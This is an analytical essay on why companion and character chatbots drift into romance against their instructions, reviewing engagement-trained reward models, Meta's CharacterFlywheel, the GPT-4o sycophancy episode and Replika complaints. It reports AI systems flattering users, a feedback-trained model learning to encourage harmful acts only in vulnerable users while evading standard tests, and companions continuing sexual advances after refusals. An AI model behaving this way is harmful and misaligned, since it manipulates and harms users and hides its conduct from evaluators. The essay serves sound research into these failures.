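Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company selected the characters' replies. GPT-J 6B, an open model that the company had fine-tuned on novels, drafted four replies, and a much smaller model, GPT-2, scored them to pick the best one (best-of-4 selection). The researchers trained three versions of this scorer on different user behaviour and compared each with using no scorer over thirty days, in groups of at least 10,000 new users.

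| What the scorer predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points. The scorer that lengthened conversations the most brought back the fewest users. Conversation length and return visits both count as "engagement", but training for one can favour different replies than training for the other.

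For persona models, the most important detail may be that the scorer's input was only the last 256 tokens of the conversation. Doubling that length didn't help. A 500-token character card at the start would soon fall outside the input, and the scorer can't penalise Penrice for breaking a rule that its input doesn't include. If tender replies get more answers than reserved ones, it will select the tender draft regardless of his card. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure adherence to characters or report which kinds of reply the scorer favoured, so it is unknown whether this happened.

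### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

The most detailed public account of engagement training is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). It describes 15 successive versions of a model, built on Llama 3.1 70B, that powers the AI characters users can create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by spring 2025.

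Each version went through the same cycle. Meta collected conversations from internal testers and, after the launch, from the public. Annotators read the character's description and the conversation, then ranked two replies by how engaging they were. In separate sessions, the annotators mildly challenged characters to see whether the characters followed their instructions. They marked any violations and rewrote the reply if both options broke the instructions.

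Meta trained a preference reward model on these rankings. Unlike Chai's scorer, this model received the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation history, so it could learn to score replies lower when they broke those instructions. It was the main source of reward. Meta also tried predicting five user reactions and kept two of the predictors, one for whether the user would continue within ten minutes and one for whether the user would give a thumbs-up.

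To make training examples, Meta had the current models generate several replies to real users' messages and kept the best one if its score was high enough. The two user predictors contributed to this ranking. Meta then fine-tuned the model on the chosen replies, used DPO for safety and style fixes, and finished with reinforcement learning against the preference model. That last stage trained only the final reply in a fixed conversation, so the model was never trained on how its own lapses affected later turns.

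Finally, Meta gave one random group of users the new version and another the previous version for a week. The table shows the changes in breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of intervals in the test period in which a person used the characters. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used them at least once. The "win rate" is how often the preference model scored the new version's reply above the old one's.

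| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52% | 50% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 54% | 59% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 64% | 66% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 67% | 64% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 71% | 44% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 59% | 57% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68% | 57% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 56% | 50% |

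The two largest gains, 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth, came from different versions. Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight releases as improvements, although version 8's estimate for breadth was slightly negative and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gains came from pictures as well as better conversation. Adding pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7 per cent in version 9, and letting characters send pictures unprompted helped version 10.

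These tests were a form of training for engagement. When one reinforcement learning method beat another by 1.5 per cent in breadth, Meta switched to it. Even if the reward had never included user reactions, choosing training methods by these tests would have moved the model towards whatever kept people using it.

### A reward model pushed too far

Version 12 looked like the best model so far on public conversations, where the preference model chose its replies 71 per cent of the time. But its users were less active than users of version 11. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The preference model had learned from a limited sample of conversations, and training pushed version 12 towards replies that scored highly only because the preference model was unreliable on them. Version 12's low win rate on internal conversations was an early sign of this problem.

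Meta then adopted a rule that the win rate should stay below 65 per cent. The results support this rule only weakly, because versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65 per cent and were among the most successful. Version 12 differed from them in having a gap of 27 points between its two win rates, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11.

A reward model that overrates tenderness could also produce a tender Penrice whom most users like less. This kind of failure complicates the popular version of the engagement explanation, in which characters turn romantic because users want romance. To tell whether users wanted romance or the reward model overrated it, one would need to know both what the model predicted and what users did after his declaration.

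### Long romances, flattering goodbyes and emojis

Three of Meta's smaller findings concern drift more directly. The first is about choosing training prompts. A common method, meant to find the hardest ones, picks those where the model's replies earn the lowest average reward. But Meta's preference model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations, whatever their difficulty, and this method selected role-play and romantic prompts at four times their normal share. Meta instead chose the prompts whose replies varied most in score.

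A fourfold excess of romance in training gives the model more practice at romantic scenes, but annotators' ratings determine what it learns to do in them. The extra practice should make Penrice more reserved if annotators penalise him for flirting against his instructions, and make him drift further if they reward it. Because Meta noticed the problem, the finding mainly shows what a less careful company might do unintentionally.

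The second finding is that the predictor of users' reactions learned to favour flattering endings, because people tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters say things like "thank you" and "have a good night". It also learned shortcuts. The proportion of positive reactions differed between kinds of conversation, including romantic role-play, so the predictor could score a reply by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply.

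That shortcut is harmless when every candidate reply belongs to the same kind of scene, but in the surgery, one draft might keep the scene a medical visit while another turns it into a romance. If romance usually draws more positive reactions, the second draft would score higher because of its genre. Meta did not report which way the ratio leaned for romance. For these reasons, Meta used the user predictors only to rank replies for fine-tuning, not as rewards in reinforcement learning.

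In the third case, Nie and colleagues tried to remove a bias towards emojis by deleting them all from the text the reward model read. The reward model could no longer reward emojis directly, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They conclude that the model copied the style of earlier turns and that training amplified the copying. Another possibility is that the reward model may have given higher scores to exuberant wording, which tends to come with emojis. Training on the same conversations with emojis removed from the earlier turns would help to separate these explanations.

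If models drift because they copy their own earlier replies, engagement training and a long conversation can reinforce each other. Studies of models imitating themselves found that a few warm replies in the history make another more likely, and training may strengthen that tendency without rewarding warmth directly. In that case, cleaning up the reward would not be enough, and Meta accordingly began to clean up the training conversations too.

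### Fewer broken instructions

The same project provides the strongest evidence against the idea that engagement training makes characters ignore their cards. A judge model checked how often each version broke its character's instructions when internal users and experts mildly challenged it. Violations included taking the wrong tone, losing a specified trait and refusing to discuss a permitted topic.

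| Version | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that broke an instruction | 26.6% | 22.6% | 17.9% | 22.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 5.8% |

On a broader set of conversations, the rate fell from about 27 to 16 per cent by version 15. Nie and colleagues credit the annotators, who mainly judged how engaging replies were but also labelled and corrected violations. They conclude that the two goals don't have to conflict.

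This shows that a company can train for engagement without weakening adherence to characters. It is also consistent with how preference tuning works, since a few raters who read the character card and penalize violations can outweigh a mild preference for warmth among raters generally. Penrice's writer would probably find that he followed his instructions more closely on version 8 than on version 2.

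The figures don't show that engagement training improved adherence, because no version had one kind of feedback without the other. Rankings by engagement might have raised violations while the labels and corrections lowered them by more. Most of the improvement also came before the public launch. By version 7 the violation rate had already fallen to 7.5 per cent, and until then Meta had relied mainly on annotators and internal testers. The steepest fall is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training on the reactions of millions of users. The broader set covers that later period, but its 16 per cent is hard to compare with the 5.8 per cent because the conversations are different.

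The starting point is also uncertain, because version 2 was already fine-tuned and Meta gives no violation rate for the original Llama with the same characters. On IFEval, the test of formatting instructions, version 2 scored 59 per cent, while the Llama 70B baseline scored 87.5. Later versions scored about 85. Later training may therefore have reduced violations partly by repairing damage from early fine-tuning.

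Neither figure measures romance separately, and an average over all instructions could hide a large change in one of them. If limits on intimacy mattered in 2 per cent of the tested replies, and violations in those replies rose from 5 to 50 per cent, the overall rate would rise by only 0.9 percentage points. Mildly challenging a character is also quite different from being a newcomer who brings soup and stays through a storm.

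The figures don't separate early replies from late ones either. A model could break fewer rules overall and still break more at reply 40 than at reply 4. Meta did find that the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47 to 63 per cent between versions 1 and 8. That may be an improvement for most characters, but for a reserved, dry doctor it could be a form of drift, even if a judge doesn't count it as a violation.

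### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up

The clearest public case of user feedback changing a model's personality involved a general assistant. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

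The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It is unclear how much the thumbs data mattered, because OpenAI's early assessment also included memory of past conversations as a possible contributor in some cases, and the company published no comparison with the thumbs signal removed.

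Before the release, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. An A/B test that measures approval can't easily reveal that a model has become sycophantic. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

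An invented example shows how adding a second signal can reverse a character's behaviour. Suppose the main reward favours a reserved Penrice as strongly as a 60 to 40 preference among raters would, which puts a flirting reply about 0.41 behind. Flirting also raises the predicted chance that the user continues from 80 to 90 per cent, and training adds that chance to the reward with a weight of $\lambda$. Flirting then gains $0.1\lambda$. With the same 5 per cent starting rate and $\beta=0.1$ as in the earlier examples, the optimum looks like this:

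| Weight on continuing, λ | Replies that flirt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 4.7% |
| 6 | 27% |
| 8 | 73% |

The raters, the users and the card are the same in every row. At low weights, training clearly favors following the card, but a fairly small further increase makes Penrice a flirt. This may be why the separate changes to GPT-4o looked harmless until OpenAI combined them.

The episode is still only indirect evidence about characters. ChatGPT had no card with instructions to be reserved, and agreeing with a user's bad idea is different from declaring love for the user. But the episode does show that training partly on user reactions can change the manner of a widely used model in a single update, and that the company's own tests can miss the change.

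### Experiments on user feedback

Simulated users let researchers go further than companies in testing bad rewards. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models, collecting new conversations and ratings each round. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded it for agreeing. Although the model had started with safety training, within a few rounds it learned to encourage them.

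The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users responsive to such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details, such as signs that they depended on the chatbot, and it still gave sensible advice to nearly everyone else. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Mixing in ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. Removing harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in one the model learned to try to talk the user out of travelling, which was subtler than lying that it had booked a flight.

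For a persona model, this means an average over many users can hide a problem. A model might keep Penrice reserved with a brisk visitor but make him tender with a lonely one, because only lonely users rewarded tenderness in training. Someone testing the model with a neutral script would conclude that the character card works. However, these conversations had only one or two turns, so they show how a model learns to treat people differently but not how a constraint weakens over a long conversation.

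In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) worked with a real product, the mental health chatbot Ash. They trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, including agreement, appreciation, insight and returning within a few days. They used combinations of these predictions to choose among candidate replies. A simulated user continued the conversations, and a separate model estimated whether a real person would come back.

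Rewarding predicted returns directly achieved less than half the gain of the best balanced combination, which used 26 signals, because a single reply has little visible effect on whether someone returns days later. Rewarding only replies that the user would agree with achieved 95 per cent of the combination's gain. But the simulated users then wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpreted as people disclosing less rather than feeling better. A company that wants people to return could therefore end up rewarding agreeableness because it is easier to learn from than return visits.

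They next trained the model on the balanced combination instead of only using it to select replies. User agreement fell in every trained version where it changed clearly, even though the reward favoured agreement, so a model does not always learn what its reward favours. Reinforcement learning also more than doubled the length of replies, from 116 to 253 words, without adding much content. Like Meta, they found that a score that is safe for choosing between replies may be unsafe as a training target. One of their trained models did increase retention in a live test with users.

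Simulated users probably exaggerate some of these effects. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared them with people and found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while people were less so. From the start, simulated users also sought a relationship more than people did. Training a model on their feedback would overrepresent users who go along with it rather than change the subject.

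### Warmth without engagement data

Models can become too agreeable without any data on user behaviour. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment that used scores from an automated judge for reinforcement learning. When the judge's written criteria described supportiveness in terms of validation, deference or avoiding conflict, training could make the model more agreeable. A company that asked only for a supportive character could therefore get a clingy, approving one.

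Chatbots used as judges can favour flattery more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them more flattering and had people, reward models and chatbots choose between the versions. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and reward models chose it at a similar rate. The chatbots chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. If this bias carries over to role-play, replacing human raters with chatbot judges could make characters more ingratiating than users want.

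*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that when ordinary preference tuning makes a model more sycophantic, it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible. So if a character becomes more affectionate after an update, that doesn't prove the company rewarded time spent in the app.

### What companies haven't disclosed

An outsider testing the engagement explanation on a particular product would need to know which user reactions its developer rewards, how heavily, and whether the reward model is given the character card. Almost no company publishes all of this. Meta's account names the signals and confirms that its preference model is given the instructions, but doesn't give the weight of the two user predictors or the proportions of the training data. OpenAI lists the types of signals it rewards, including whether users like the answers,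 but not their relative weights. Zhu and colleagues don't disclose the base or size of the model they deployed. Nie and colleagues describe the methods of Character.AI and Replika, two of the best-known companion services, as opaque.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* notes that chatbot companies often say they don't optimise for time spent. A company can truthfully say this while rewarding thumbs-up reactions or return visits, and Chai's results show that rewarding other signals can do more to bring people back than rewarding conversation length. The statement also doesn't cover A/B tests, which can favour affectionate models even when the reward contains no user data.

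A direct test would train two models from the same starting point, one with the user signals and one without, and have both play the same characters in long conversations with friendly users. If Penrice declares his love more often when played by the model trained with the user signals, those signals are responsible. Meta has run similar comparisons between training recipes and published engagement results, but it has not published how often the models broke character constraints.

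## Romance and escalation in companion apps, and which explanation fits

Companies haven't published how often their characters break rules against romance, so most of the evidence comes from users. The largest collections of reports are about Replika, an app made by Luka. Each user talks to one companion and can set it to be a friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner.

### Complaints and screenshots from Replika

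Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, started with 154,315 English Google Play Store reviews of the app, written between 2017 and 2023. They dropped very short and long reviews, kept the 35,105 with a negative tone, and used GPT-3.5 to find complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour. Human readers rejected 240 of the 1,040 reviews that GPT-3.5 flagged, which left 800. The researchers then grouped these by what had happened, and a review could belong to several groups.

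| Complaint | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances continued after the user objected | 177 | 22% |
| The app sent or requested unwanted photos | 106 | 13% |
| Advances led to an offer of a paid subscription | 93 | 12% |
| Settings, downvotes or stop commands failed | 85 | 11% |
| Advances came early in the conversation | 79 | 10% |
| Role-play became uncomfortable | 23 | 3% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 40% |

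The 85 reviews about failed safeguards come closest to reports of a broken character constraint. One reviewer had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent flirting, and the companion flirted anyway. But we can't tell from the reviews whether the app passed that setting to the model as an instruction, so the model may never have received the rule it appeared to break.

The timing varied too. One reviewer reported sexual advances within five minutes, while another wrote that the flirting began only after some time. A third received an offer of blurred lingerie pictures in the seventh message. Such offers probably came from a sales feature rather than the model, and seven messages leave little time for instructions to lose their effect.

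*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 35,390 conversation excerpts from screenshots that 10,149 users had posted on Replika's Reddit forum up to March 2023. The researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand for 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, and GPT-4o coded the rest. Of the harmful instances they identified, 1,678 (16.3 per cent) were sexual misconduct, mostly advances that the user had refused. Another 1,036 (10 per cent) were antisocial behaviour, such as simulated theft, and 825 (8 per cent) were physical aggression.

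Users provoked some of that escalation. In one popular challenge, forum members gave their companion a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. GPT-4o may also have flagged too many excerpts as harmful. The researchers found harm in 23 per cent of a random sample they coded by hand, compared with 29 per cent for the whole collection.

### Why complaints don't give a rate

The 1,678 cases make up 16.3 per cent of the harmful instances and 4.7 per cent of all the excerpts. Neither figure measures how often a conversation with Replika turned into harassment, because users chose which moments to post. Very different rates can produce the same number of reports. Suppose an app has a million users and receives 800 complaints. If one affected user in ten complains, 0.8 per cent of users were affected, but if only one in a thousand does, the figure is 80 per cent.

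Selection can also distort what reviews show about timing. A user who gets a sexual advance in the first five minutes can delete the app and leave a bad review, while one who gets it after six months of friendly conversation has more reason to stay and may not mention it. Reviews therefore probably overstate how often advances come early.

Changes in complaints over time are a little more informative, as long as people's willingness to complain stays the same. Namvarpour and colleagues found that the share of reviews complaining of harassment peaked at 2.97 per cent in December 2022, a few months after Replika's companions began sending erotic selfies. But press coverage can prompt complaints, and users' interests change. Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi studied 3,383 Reddit posts by people who described a romance with an AI companion in *Technically Love* (2026). Between 2017 and 2025, the posts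 shifted from the relationships themselves towards platform rules and technical problems. A rise in complaints about updates could partly reflect that shift.

### What users ask characters for

On Character.AI, users write characters for one another, so what they write shows what people want before any model has replied. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, analysed 2.1 million English greetings, the opening messages that creators write for their characters. The most popular romantic theme was the secret school crush. Mafia romances and arranged marriages were also among the fifteen most used themes. In some greetings about boyfriends, the man is emotionally distant and the user has to win his love. Two readers judged the user to be less powerful than the other characters in 43 per cent of a sample of greetings, and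 more powerful in 17 per cent.

Kieserman and colleagues read the full descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters and 1,000 chosen at random:

| What the description sets up | Popular | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Intimacy with the user | 63% | 51% |
| A relationship that could go either way | 32% | 43% |
| A clearly non-intimate relationship | 5% | 6% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Obsessive or possessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
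| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

Only about one character in twenty is clearly meant to avoid intimacy, as Penrice is. Many creators also ask for escalation, so a character who turns jealous and possessive by the tenth message may be following the character card exactly.

Explicit rules may also be rare. Lee and Joseph found a long "definition", the field with the most room for rules, for only 4 per cent of characters. The true share may be higher, since Wei, Zhang and Tyson report in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (2026) that most characters on such platforms don't show their full definitions. Still, many complaints about unwanted romance probably concern characters whose cards never forbade it, so although those users have good reason to be annoyed, the model hasn't drifted from a rule.

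Neither study of Character.AI observed conversations, so both show what creators hoped for rather than what the characters did.

### How romance can arise without engagement training

Models tend to imitate a character's earlier messages, and the greeting is the first of these. If Penrice's greeting has him hold the newcomer's wrist a moment too long, that one line can lead the model to write him flirting later. Hints like this appear even in cards for family roles. Kieserman and colleagues quote a card that casts the user as a crime boss's daughter and describes the father as handsome and "extremely buff".

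Users can also start the romance themselves. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) reports that a quarter of the more than one billion messages sent to the chatbot Kuki were sexual or romantic, although its maker says it is designed to deflect advances. According to CBS News, Character.AI said that bad responses often come from users who are trying to elicit them. The company was facing lawsuits at the time and had an interest in saying so, but the Kuki figure makes the claim plausible.

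Users' wishes can reach the model through training too. In Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, Razi suggests that Replika harassed people because Luka had trained it on users' conversations. The review study didn't test this. This explanation differs from engagement training because a model that imitates conversations in which most users wanted romance will offer romance to someone who wants a friend, even if the developer never rewarded it for keeping people in the app.

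The third source is fiction. To predict the next line of a story well, a base model needs some estimate of what kind of story it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after Penrice's card and the first visit the odds of a romance are 1 to 19, or about 5 per cent. A gift of soup is twice as common in romances as in other stories. A storm that traps two people together is five times as common, and a late-night remark about a quiet house three times. If these cues are independent, each one multiplies the odds:

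$$\frac{1}{19}\times 2\times 5\times 3=\frac{30}{19}$$

The probability of a romance is now about 61 per cent, even though the newcomer never asked for one, the card has as much influence as before, and nobody rewarded the model for affection. Because the rise is gradual, the character would seem to the user to be slowly wearing down.

Penrice's reserve might even cue the model to write romance. The distant man whom the user has to win over is a stock figure on Character.AI, and in novels, a man who is said never to flirt often ends up flirting. If models pick up this convention, the rule against flirting could partly defeat its purpose. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to compare "never flirts with the user" with a plainer wording, such as "this story contains no romance".

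Later training can favour restraint, so the fiction in a chatbot's training data doesn't determine how it will behave. The general-purpose models in ANIMASK tended to tone down the romance in love stories. But companies that make companion apps often fine-tune their models for less restricted dialogue, as Wei and colleagues point out, and that could lead the models to follow the conventions of fiction again.

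### Same character, different software

If a company changes its model or filter while the characters stay the same, a change in behaviour can't come from the character card. The clearest case is Replika, from which Luka removed erotic role-play in early February 2023. Tong's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* describes Travis Butterworth, whose companion, Lily Rose, had been his romantic partner for three years and suddenly began to rebuff him. In March, Luka let anyone who had joined before February switch back to the old version. Butterworth did so and told Tong that Lily Rose was immediately sexual again.

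This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because the behaviour changed when Luka changed the software and changed back when the old version returned. It shows that something under Luka's control determined whether the companion was sexual. The behaviour also returned quickly, which suggests that it didn't require a long new conversation, although three years of shared history may have helped.

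It doesn't show which part of the software was responsible. Analytics India Magazine reported that the February update also moved Replika from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 20 billion, while Luka added filters. After the change, companions answered sexual suggestions with a stock line about doing something both were comfortable with, which looks more like a filter than a change of character. A filter can hide a model's tendency without removing it. Butterworth also wanted the romance, so his experience is weak evidence about someone who had chosen the "brother" setting.

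The episode also doesn't explain why the old version was sexual. Replika's former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, told Tong that the company put more emphasis on sexual content after seeing that it could increase subscriptions. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, denied that it had lured users with promises of sex. According to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, feedback that romantic conversations eased loneliness had persuaded the company to allow them. In both Rodichev's account and The Decoder's, users' reactions shaped the product, but a company can respond to such reactions by changing its features, advertising or policy without training the model on them.

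Kuyda wrote that by August 2021 Replika was using its own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that the move to this model contributed to a rise in harassment complaints. The sharpest rise came later, though, with the erotic selfies. Users had also complained as early as 2017, years before Replika used GPT-2, so training on feedback may have made the problem worse but can't have started it.

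The evidence from Character.AI is less clear. In 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* (2024), users said that in June of that year their characters had suddenly become curt, stopped responding to romance and got stuck in loops. One woman who had talked to several versions of Astarion, a vampire from the game *Baldur's Gate 3*, said she could no longer tell them apart. The company denied making "major changes" but said it was always running tests, so some users might have used a different version.

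If different characters really became alike at the same moment, the cause was probably the model or the platform rather than their cards. However, the only evidence is the impressions of users who had read each other's complaints, and nobody saved test conversations from before and after. The reported change was also towards less romance, so it doesn't explain why characters become romantic, although a platform can apparently make them less so overnight.

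Six months later, Character.AI announced a definite change to its software. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that the company had developed a separate model for teenagers. The company told CBS News that this model had more conservative limits, "particularly when it comes to romantic content". A character open to both groups could therefore run on two models with the same card, which would make a good experiment. The company hasn't published a comparison, and a comparison based on ordinary use would be hard to interpret because teenagers and adults write different things.

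In 2026 the company replaced several popular models with one called PipSqueak 2. Users quoted in 404 Media's *Lobotomized* disliked it. One found it generic, while another called it far too dramatic. New content filters arrived at about the same time, so even a complaint that everyone shared could have come from either the model or the filters.

Wei and colleagues made the opposite comparison, keeping the platform the same and changing the character, in a safety audit of 16 character platforms. On each platform, they randomly divided 5,000 difficult questions among 100 popular characters, 50 per character, and then did the same with 100 other characters. The platforms gave unsafe answers 65.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 17.7 per cent for ordinary language models. Safety also varied between characters on the same platform, and it was correlated with the character's personality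 and relationship to the user. So the character card seems to matter as well as the platform, although some of the variation may come from which questions each character received.

Each question began a new chat, so long conversations can't explain the high rate of unsafe answers. But the questions asked for harmful material, and a character that explains how to commit fraud when asked won't necessarily declare its love unprompted.

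### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions about when a character drifts, where it ends up and what would stop it. User and genre influence is a fourth possible explanation because it could produce the same transcript as the other three.

| Explanation | When drift starts | Direction | Follows the model or the card | Effect of a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
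| Attractor | After some turns, then it persists | The same endpoint from different openings | The model | Brief, then the pattern returns |
| Engagement training | Possibly from the first replies | Whatever users rewarded, such as affection | The model, and it changes with the reward | Small, unless training also rewarded obeying the card |
| Dilution | Late, and more often as the chat grows | What the model would do without the card | Both: the card fades, the model fills the gap | Large, while the reminder is recent |
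| User or genre influence | When the greeting, user or scene suggests romance | Whatever suits the scene | Mainly the card and the user | Partial, if the scene still invites romance |

The next table uses only evidence from companion and character apps. "Empty" means that none of the evidence tests the prediction.

| Explanation | When drift starts | Direction | Follows the model or the card | Effect of a reminder |
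|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractor | Empty | Empty | Weak support: Replika changed with its software | Empty |
| Engagement training | Weak support: some advances came within minutes | Weak support: some advances led to paid offers | Weak support: Replika changed with its software | Empty |
| Dilution | Weakly against: some advances came within minutes | Empty | Empty | Weakly against: companions ignored fresh refusals |
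| User or genre influence | Mixed: many greetings start with romance, but advances also reached users who wanted a friend | Weak support: most popular characters are written for intimacy | Mixed: characters on one platform differ, but Replika changed with its software | Empty |

The entry about fresh refusals covers cases where a user writes "stop" and the companion carries on. The instruction is in the latest message, so distance can't explain why the model ignores it. But the complaints leave out users whose companion did stop, and a small model from 2021 may have been bad at following instructions of any kind. A refusal also isn't the same as repeating the card, so these cases are at most a hint about what a reminder would do.

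Something in the product itself best explains Replika's advances before February 2023. They reached people who had asked for a friend or a brother, some came within minutes, and the sexual behaviour stopped and returned when the software changed. Engagement training could have been the cause, but sales features or imitation of other users' conversations would explain the evidence just as well. Dilution of the instructions in a long conversation is the weakest explanation for the early advances, though it may have contributed in long friendships that turned sexual after months.

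A simpler explanation for unwanted romance on Character.AI is that the models follow romantic cues. Most popular characters invite intimacy and their greetings often open a love story, so a model will sometimes propose marriage after one compliment. The company has also spent years restricting sexual content rather than encouraging it. Cues are a weaker explanation when a parent character flirts with its child, which users also reported, unless the card contained hints like those in the crime boss's description. One user guessed that the models had learned this from fan fiction about dubious consent.

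The evidence from these apps doesn't show whether romance is an attractor. Finding out would require transcripts from users who don't encourage romance, and those users don't usually publish them.

### The missing experiment

None of the 2026 studies comes very close to testing these explanations together. Wei and colleagues studied many real characters, but only with single questions, and they propose multi-turn conversations as a next step.

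The experiment would start with Penrice's card, including the line "never flirts with the user", and three matched models. The first is a base model that continues the conversation as a written script. The second is the same model after ordinary preference tuning. The third is tuned the same way as the second, with the same prompts, penalty and number of steps, but its reward also includes the predicted chance that the user will continue.

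As in the proposed test for an attractor, the simulated user would be friendly without seeking romance. If Penrice declared his love, the user would neither encourage nor scold him, and would go back to talking about the wrist. A second model would check that the user's messages don't invite romance. Half the conversations would be ordinary surgery visits and half would lead to the night of the storm, so that the scene's influence could be measured separately.

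Each conversation would run for 100 replies, and the researchers would compare breaches after 5, 20, 50 and 100. In half of the conversations, the software would repeat the card every five replies. The judge would have to check what Penrice does as well as what he says. Chang and colleagues cite tests in which companion systems objected to an act and then went along with it. A doctor who says "I mustn't" while taking the newcomer's hand has still broken the rule.

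The three models, two stories and two reminder conditions make 12 groups. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of conversations with a breach in two groups, the usual formula for the number of conversations needed in each is

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Telling 5 per cent from 10 per cent requires an $n$ of about 430, so the whole experiment needs roughly 5,200 conversations and half a million replies from Penrice. 404 Media reported in 2024 that Character.AI was handling around 20,000 queries a second, a rate at which half a million replies would take less than half a minute.

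Comparing short and long conversations matters because engagement training could make breaches more common from the start or make them increase faster. Suppose the preference-tuned model flirts 1 per cent of the time around the fifth reply and 3 per cent around the hundredth, while the engagement-tuned model goes from 4 to 14 per cent. Engagement training has then added 3 percentage points at the start and 11 at the end. The 8-point difference is the additional erosion caused by engagement training, which a short test would have missed.

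Repeating the card would show how much of that increase comes from dilution. If it brings the engagement-tuned model back from 14 to 4 per cent, the card's fading influence probably explains most of the rise, and the remaining 4 per cent was there from the start. If the rate stays near 14, replacing Penrice's recent tender replies with reserved ones would help distinguish self-imitation from an attractor.

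Running the same scenes on the base model would test the influence of fiction. If it also writes a declaration of love during the storm but not during an ordinary visit, the story is enough to produce the romance, and Penrice could still fall for the newcomer even if a company removed every engagement signal from its training.
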